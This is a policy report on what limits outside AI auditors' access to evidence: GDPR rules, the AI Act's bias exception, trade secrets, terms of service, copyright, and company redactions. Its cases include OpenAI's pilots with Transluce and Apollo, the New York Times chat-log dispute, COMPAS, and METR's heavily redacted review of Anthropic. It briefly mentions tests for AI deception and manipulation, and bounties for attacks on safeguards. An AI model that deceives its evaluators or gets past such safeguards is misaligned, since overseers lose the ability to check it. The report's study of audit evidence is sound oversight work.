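Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will see a few models, at least one of them internal, along with raw reasoning, many transcripts and safety documents. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment,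 and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

On Brundage and colleagues' scale, Transluce's pilot has the length of an AAL-1 audit and some of the documents of an AAL-2 audit. Apollo's pilot is closer to AAL-2 in its access to models and training, but its access to staff is weaker. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management would probably not come forward on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other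 staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The terms also limit what reaches the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Under the November agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can at least tell where the evidence is limited.

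Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even though such models can do harm before the public knows they exist. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to do so.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it issued in September include time to fix findings before they become public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delay is sensible for a working attack, since early publication would help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding about how OpenAI makes decisions, which gives an attacker little to exploit. Delay also makes a finding more likely to be out of date when it appears.

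## How privacy law limits the evidence auditors can use

Raw transcripts and internal records contain information about other people as well as the company. Companies often resist auditors' requests because they want to protect trade secrets, but privacy law can prevent even a willing company from sharing these records. The main privacy law in Europe is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds American developers when they offer services to people in the EU.

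The GDPR covers any information about a living person who can be identified from it, alone or in combination with other information. Much audit evidence fits that description. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Incident records may name the user, the victim and the staff who responded, and training data scraped from the web contains many biographies and forum posts. An auditor who checks a hiring system for discrimination needs to know each applicant's sex or ethnicity. Internal messages about why a company released a model are also partly data about the employees who wrote them.

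Data generally remains personal after a company replaces names with codes if someone could still identify the people in it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that whether such data is personal can depend on who holds it. A log may be personal data for the company that holds the key to the codes but not for an auditor who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Only anonymous data is fully exempt from the rules. A conversation in which a nurse describes her ward, her diagnosis and her dispute with a manager is hard to make anonymous without removing what the auditor wanted to read.

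### What the GDPR requires, step by step

Suppose an auditor asks to read a million real conversations to find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. She and the company first need a lawful basis, which means one of the GDPR's six grounds for using personal data. Consent is impractical because the company would have to ask every user, and the users with the most to hide might be the ones who refuse. A legal obligation is another ground, but it must come from EU or member state law, so neither the yearly audit that Illinois requires nor the White House accord counts. That usually leaves "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its reasons for the audit against its users' interests and be able to defend the result to a regulator.

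Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collected conversations in order to answer them cannot reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Scientific research and statistics count as compatible if there are safeguards, but a commercial audit may not be either. The company can remove much of this doubt by telling users in advance that outside auditors may read their conversations, but this doesn't help with logs it has already collected.

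Data minimisation requires that the data an auditor receives be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. A company can cite this rule to justify handing over 10,000 conversations instead of a million. But 10,000 conversations are too few to measure rare failures, and a sample too small to answer the auditor's question does not meet the rule's requirement that data be adequate.

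In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how such cuts affect an audit by simulating audits for racial bias on two models. One model predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. When they cut the sample by 70 per cent, the share of estimates that fell within the full audit's confidence interval dropped from 100 to 68 per cent on average. In one case, the model labelled Black parolees as future reoffenders more often than White parolees, by 7 percentage points, but more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 per cent of samples of 500, showed a higher rate for White parolees. Removing weak predictors from the data had little effect on the audits, but removing one important predictor could mislead an auditor who had to run the model herself.

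An audit can still work under data minimisation if the auditor gets the right summary. Zaccour and colleagues obtained accurate results from tables that gave only the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, even after they added random noise to protect individuals, provided the sample was large enough. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it examined the tax authority's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. However, an auditor who relies on a table has to trust whoever compiled it and can't tell from it why the system failed.

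The GDPR also requires a company to delete personal data once the company no longer needs it for the purpose it was collected for, so the data may be gone before the auditor arrives.

The hardest rule to satisfy is the ban on processing special-category data, which includes data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) lists ten exceptions to the ban. Legitimate interests is not one of them, so an auditor who relies on it as a lawful basis also needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a specific law. In the medical example, nearly every conversation the auditor wants to read is about someone's health. Sex and age are not special categories, so it is legally easier to audit a system for sex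 discrimination than for ethnic discrimination.

### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination but also restricts the data that would reveal it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the GDPR had no specific EU-level exemption for detecting bias, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted. Article 10(5) of the Act created one. *It's complicated* (2025) pointed out that this exemption applied only to high-risk systems, a legal class that includes many systems used in hiring and credit. Only a system's provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market, could use the exemption.

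The EU widened the exception in July 2026 through amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers (the organisations that use a system). Its preamble gives the example of scoring tools that assess applications for public permits and can exclude some groups. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

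Article 4a sets strict conditions. The company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must pseudonymise and secure the sensitive data, control and document who sees it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. No other party may receive or access the data.

The condition on other parties is a serious problem for outside auditors, whom Article 4a never mentions. Read literally, it lets a company measure its own bias but not show the underlying records to anyone who might check the measurement. A company could argue that an auditor working under contract and on its instructions is not another party, but an auditor who takes the company's instructions on how to handle the evidence is hardly independent. The auditor could instead write the test, have the company's staff run it and see only the totals, but she would then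 have to trust that the ethnicity records were genuine, unless privacy-preserving computation let her verify them. The Commission's 2021 draft, which *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) reproduces, required security measures and limits on reuse but contained no bar on other parties.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, reported by the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities had recommended limiting the wider exception so that companies could use sensitive data for this purpose only where strictly necessary and within a clearly defined scope.

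Article 4a's permission to use sensitive personal data to look for bias already applies, but the duty it was written to support does not. The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which include looking for bias, now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For other systems, Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias. The permission also covers only bias, so an auditor cannot rely on it to read conversations about people's health for dangerous advice.

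A separate proposal, the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR. According to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, it would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and would add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets. These changes would mainly help developers and are not aimed at outside auditors. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports on its page *Digitaler Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

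### When the auditor has to guess

Most institutions that audit for fairness lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025). Some never collected it, and some of the people assessed decline to give it. An auditor without records may try to infer ethnicity from names or addresses. The GDPR still applies to these inferences, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the regulation's ban on processing sensitive data also covers information that reveals such data indirectly. Inferring ethnicity can also reverse the audit's conclusion.

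Take a hiring system that selects 50 per cent of applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B, with equal numbers in each group. US employment practice has a rule of thumb, the four-fifths test, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Here the ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60, so the system fails. Now suppose the auditor guesses group membership and is wrong about 30 per cent of the people in each group. Of those she labels A, 70 per cent belong to A and 30 per cent to B, and the reverse holds for those she labels B. She therefore measures these selection rates:

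labelled A: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

labelled B: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%

The ratio is now 0.82, and the same system passes.

| Share of each group mislabelled | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | Fails |
| 10% | 48% | 32% | 0.67 | Fails |
| 20% | 46% | 34% | 0.74 | Fails |
| 30% | 44% | 36% | 0.82 | Passes |
| 40% | 42% | 38% | 0.90 | Passes |

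If e is the share mislabelled, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. In this example, the system starts to pass when e reaches about 28 per cent.

An auditor who knows how often she misclassifies applicants can correct for it. If her errors shrink the gap to 0.4 of its true size, she can divide a measured gap of 8 points by 0.4 to get the true gap of 20. But to learn her error rate, she needs the real group membership of at least some applicants, and the ban on special-category data covers that information too. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5, so she needs about six times as many applicants for the same precision. The correction fails if her errors are related to who is selected. If an employer rejects people from certain postcodes and the auditor guesses ethnicity from postcodes, she may measure a gap wider than the real one.

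Incomplete records do less damage to some other parts of a fairness audit, such as choosing how to build a model. Tomar used American census survey data to simulate audits that recommend one of five ways to build a prediction model, and hid some or all of the group labels from the methods being compared. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37 per cent of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed, which also changed the data sampled, changed it in 54 per cent. The experiment suggests that a company can often choose a method with partial records. Because Tomar used the true labels to measure the results, it doesn't show that an auditor can measure discrimination with guessed labels.

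### Evidence that no longer exists

Even an auditor with every permission she needs may find that the evidence has been deleted. Under Article 4a, a company that corrects an ethnic bias must then delete the sensitive data it used, so an auditor cannot afterwards repeat the measurement that showed the bias had disappeared. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a set of compliance questions for companies, including whether they log deletions in a form that others can verify. Such a log shows when the company deleted the data, but not whether it had analysed the data correctly. It would be better for the auditor to check the analysis before the deletion, or for the company to keep the totals for each group, which are usually not personal data if the groups are large.

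Some companies never recorded the evidence auditors need. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. If a company keeps them only that long, it will have deleted half the year's logs by the time of an annual audit.

The logs that users haven't deleted may also be unrepresentative. A person who asked a chatbot for help with a crime has more reason to delete the conversation than one who asked for a recipe. If harmful conversations are rare, and users delete half of them and a tenth of the rest, the harmful rate an auditor measures in the remaining logs is about 56 per cent of the true rate.

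Privacy advocates generally regard early deletion as good practice. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made this point about chatbot companies in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, arguing that data minimisation means not keeping data longer than needed. But auditors often need data after the company has stopped needing it. A law that requires audits should therefore specify how long companies must keep the evidence.

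### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In an ongoing copyright case against OpenAI, a court balanced users' privacy against access to their conversations. The New York Times and the other publishers suing the company wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. This is much like an auditor's question about how often a model misbehaves in real use.

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversation logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

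OpenAI (2025) objected that the order exposed the private conversations of millions of people who had no part in the case. It said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the logs were irrelevant to their claims that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant logs out of 20 million.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He agreed that three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the material. He also accepted that logs without copied text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein noted that ChatGPT's users had given their data to the company voluntarily. He found no rule requiring a court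 to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

From an auditor's point of view, the court was right to reject the filtered version. An auditor who receives only the conversations that match a company's search terms cannot calculate a failure rate, because she doesn't know how many conversations the company searched or what the terms missed. Even an honest search can miss the most important records, as Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents did. But an unfiltered set of 20 million logs would still contain only about two cases of a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

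In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. The two sides were to agree on how to remove identifying details. Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness had not been properly prepared and that his answers had frustrated the questioning, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

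In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that the company deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, replaced millions of the logs the publishers had requested, and redacted the sample so heavily that it became "unusable". If the publishers' allegations are true, an auditor could overcome privacy objections and still receive evidence of little value.

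The publishers could also ask a court to compel the other side to produce evidence, which most auditors cannot do. The judges applied American litigation rules, not the GDPR, so a European regulator might weigh privacy against the need for evidence differently.

### Privacy as a reason to refuse

Companies sometimes cite privacy when no privacy rule requires them to refuse access to data. In 2020, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory began studying political advertising on Facebook with a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the adverts they saw. Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts on 3 August 2021. It said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and cited its obligations under a 2019 privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names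 Facebook displayed publicly.

Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to reject the argument. He said that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had not consulted the agency before it acted. Facebook had reason to be careful with researchers, because its worst privacy scandal began when an academic passed data on millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. That danger called for checks on what the extension collected, but the order did not require a ban. An auditor who meets a similar refusal should ask the company which rule it relies on, and can then put the question to the regulator.

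Privacy law can also help outsiders obtain evidence, because the GDPR gives people a right to copies of their own data. Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights as workers, according to netzpolitik.org. A European Trade Union Institute study, also reported by netzpolitik.org, concludes that the data omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

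The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform is based. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and show that she can keep the data secure and needs it to study risks to society or the measures meant to reduce them. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. Zaccour and colleagues note that platforms should anonymise or pseudonymise personal data unless doing so would make the research impossible.

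The route for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. An older part of the law already required platforms to let researchers study data that anyone can see, such as public posts, and enforcement of that requirement has produced the clearest results so far. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made public data so burdensome to obtain that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable material. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

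Most auditors of AI companies could not use the researchers' route. A commercial audit firm would not meet the requirement to be independent of commercial interests, and a developer's unreleased models are not part of a large platform or search engine. The same Act's audit duty is a closer precedent. It requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. An equivalent duty for AI developers in EU law would provide the lawful basis that an American statute or a voluntary accord cannot, although auditors would still need an exception for special-category data.

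## How trade secrets, copyright and contracts limit the evidence

Even when evidence contains no personal data, a company may withhold it from an auditor or forbid her to publish it, because the company regards it as a trade secret or because a contract restricts its use. Withholding the evidence weakens the auditor's conclusion, while a ban on publication doesn't weaken it but prevents anyone else from checking it.

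### What trade-secret law protects

American and European law define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that has commercial value because others don't know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training methods, the mix of data in a training run and the settings of a safety filter can all qualify. Unlike a patent, which requires publication and expires, a trade secret is protected for as long as it stays secret, so a company that lets an auditor publish one permanently loses that protection.

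A trade secret stays legally protected when a company shows it to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. Trade-secret law therefore gives the company a good reason to require a confidentiality contract, but not to refuse access altogether. Where no law requires the audit, however, the company can refuse without a reason. Anthropic was free to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute because the testing was voluntary.

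In both the United States and the EU, a person may generally work out a trade secret by studying a product she obtained lawfully, unless she has agreed not to. American law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. EU law excuses disclosures that expose misconduct in the public interest. An auditor who finds a reckless but lawful practice at an American company would usually have no such protection for disclosing it if her contract bound her to silence.

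### A secret score in a criminal court

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The scores rated him a high risk, and the judge cited them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

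Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treated the program's weighting of inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that a court could not fairly sentence him using a score he could not examine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

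The court did restrict future use of the program. A judge may not let the score decide the sentence, and any report that contains a score must carry a written warning that Northpointe keeps its method secret, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's offenders, and that researchers had questioned in some studies whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. A judge who reads this learns that the evidence is incomplete, but not how far to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

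Being able to check the inputs, as the court described, is not always enough to challenge a score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, whom a New York board denied parole in 2016 after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found that an officer had wrongly recorded him as having disciplinary problems in prison, but he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score because the weights were secret.

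Outsiders audited COMPAS without access to the trade secret. Reporters at ProPublica used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one county, then checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among people not charged again, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of White defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Statisticians later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. The dispute was therefore about what fairness means, and both sides could argue it using public data. But that data did not show why the program gave a particular person a particular score, which Loomis and Rodríguez wanted to know.

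### An authority that weighs the secret

Since the EU Court of Justice's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a company in the EU can no longer settle such a dispute by declaring its method secret. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the company relied partly on trade secrecy to avoid a full answer.

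The court held that the GDPR entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, and Rodríguez needed this kind of answer. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body, rather than the company, then weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much she may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

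Auditors gain little from the ruling directly. The right belongs to the subject of an automated decision with serious effects, and it covers only that decision. An auditor cannot use it to find out how often a system makes mistakes, or whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon. A legislature that wanted to give auditors a right of access could copy the procedure, though the authority would need staff able to judge whether a claimed secret is genuine.

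### Terms of service and copyright

Anyone who wants to test a public chatbot usually has to accept the company's terms of service first. These commonly forbid users to reverse-engineer the model, bypass its safeguards, collect its outputs automatically or use them to train a competing model. A safety tester may need to do several of these things. The company can close the tester's account, so it seldom has to sue. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen from its image generator after he showed that it would produce near copies of frames from well-known films.

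Criminal law has become less of a threat to researchers. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind private companies, and it does not clearly protect someone who tests for bias or dangerous advice instead of security flaws.

Copyright law creates similar uncertainty. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, and one covers good-faith research into security flaws. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused it on the Register's recommendation.

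In explaining the refusal, the Register found that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing anyone's account. The decision did not make AI safety research illegal, and a tester who only types awkward questions into a chatbot probably does not bypass a lock as the statute defines it. Researchers can request an exemption again in the round that ends in October 2027, but they mostly need changes to the contracts.

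In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. An independent body could help decide who qualifies. More than 350 researchers, journalists and advocates signed an open letter in support. The promise not to suspend accounts is the more valuable one, because suspension is the usual penalty. It is also harder to keep, because a company's monitoring software cannot easily distinguish a researcher asking about nerve agents from someone who intends to use them.

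These protections are still voluntary. Several developers have disclosure policies that protect security researchers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard promise of protection for AI research, but it covers only the systems of companies that adopt it. No federal statute gives AI safety testers equivalent protection.

Permission to test often comes with limits on what the tester may publish. Oracle's database licences have long barred customers from publishing performance tests without the company's consent, a practice that began after the computer scientist David DeWitt reported unflattering results in the 1980s. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal attack on ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, on condition that participants sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers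 and their findings. Secrecy about a database's speed protects only the seller, but it is easy to defend for a working attack on biological safeguards.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case so far of an evaluator seeing a frontier developer's evidence but being unable to publish it. METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, capabilities could advance faster than safety work, or faster than anyone outside the company can follow.

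METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

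Anthropic gave METR figures on several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called this access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so despite its deep outside-the-box access, it relied on the company's records for the benchmark scores.

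Anthropic announced a wider arrangement while this work was under way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic may require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The published part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

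| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in the index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95 per cent interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR said that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Readers who have only the index cannot tell whether progress accelerated slightly or dramatically. At 1.1 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress in the past year, compared with almost three years' worth at 2.9 times.

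METR also judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may speed up by less than that, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run.

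### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it cut these details because they were confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

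METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. Every redaction that mattered to its conclusions appears in the table or in a note at the relevant point in the text.

The table lets readers discount each of METR's conclusions separately. Someone who distrusts withheld evidence can rely on the index for the rate of progress and give less weight to the claim about AI's share. But readers can't redo calculations from a description of the withheld data, or know whether another expert would have interpreted the data as METR did.

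Readers lose most from redaction where METR reports that it found nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A report of a bottleneck has some value even without details, but when an evaluator reports finding none, readers need to know where she looked, just as they need to know what an auditor tested before they rely on a clean result.

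METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because competent evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Other specialists might have seen something METR missed, but they cannot examine the redacted material.

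Redactions on this scale are avoidable. In its pilot report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### The private report and the public one

On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released a public version of the risk report in August and let METR read a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

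Brinsa compares the wording of the two versions, which gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

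A reader of the public wording would probably have imagined a figure well below 2, and would not have learned that Anthropic thought it might have passed that point. Technically, 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high gives the wording some support, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It is hard to see how admitting uncertainty could have helped a competitor build a better model, so the usual reason for redaction does not explain this omission, which only someone with both versions could have noticed.

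METR had found similar problems in the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with that conclusion, largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Part of the argument drew on an employee survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

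METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material behind the assessment, including an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents. An earlier review had also given METR five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report. An evaluator with such material can correct a company's account even when she can't publish it, and readers benefit if they trust her.

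### Reasons for secrecy and their cost

Security is the easiest reason to accept for restricting access to evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who holds this information also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Keeping the evidence on the company's own equipment, as the six embedded employees do, reduces this danger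 without hiding anything from the evaluator.

The concern about rivals is harder to judge. In most audits, the evidence that a product is dangerous is separate from the information needed to make it, but the two overlap in an audit of research acceleration. A chart showing which stages of training have sped up, and by how much, would help readers judge METR's conclusion, but it would also show other developers where to invest. If faster progress is the danger, publishing the chart could add to the risk METR was trying to measure. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made this argument on X, according to the Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

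But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular cut, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would give the same reason. The argument also justifies withholding methods better than withholding results, since a rival learns little from the number of employees who think a model could replace them, or from the company's own doubts about an estimate.

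Anthropic has had difficulty supporting its own claims for the same reason. When the capabilities of its Mythos model jumped, the company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI. According to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". METR later judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, which gives such claims some support beyond the company's word.

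*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the fullest case for publishing evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, six weeks before the Anthropic assessment appeared. She thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She argues that publishing evidence would also let developers copy each other's safety practices, which they can't easily discuss in private, and would bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development. Evaluators would have to show their reasoning, so people could judge them and a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

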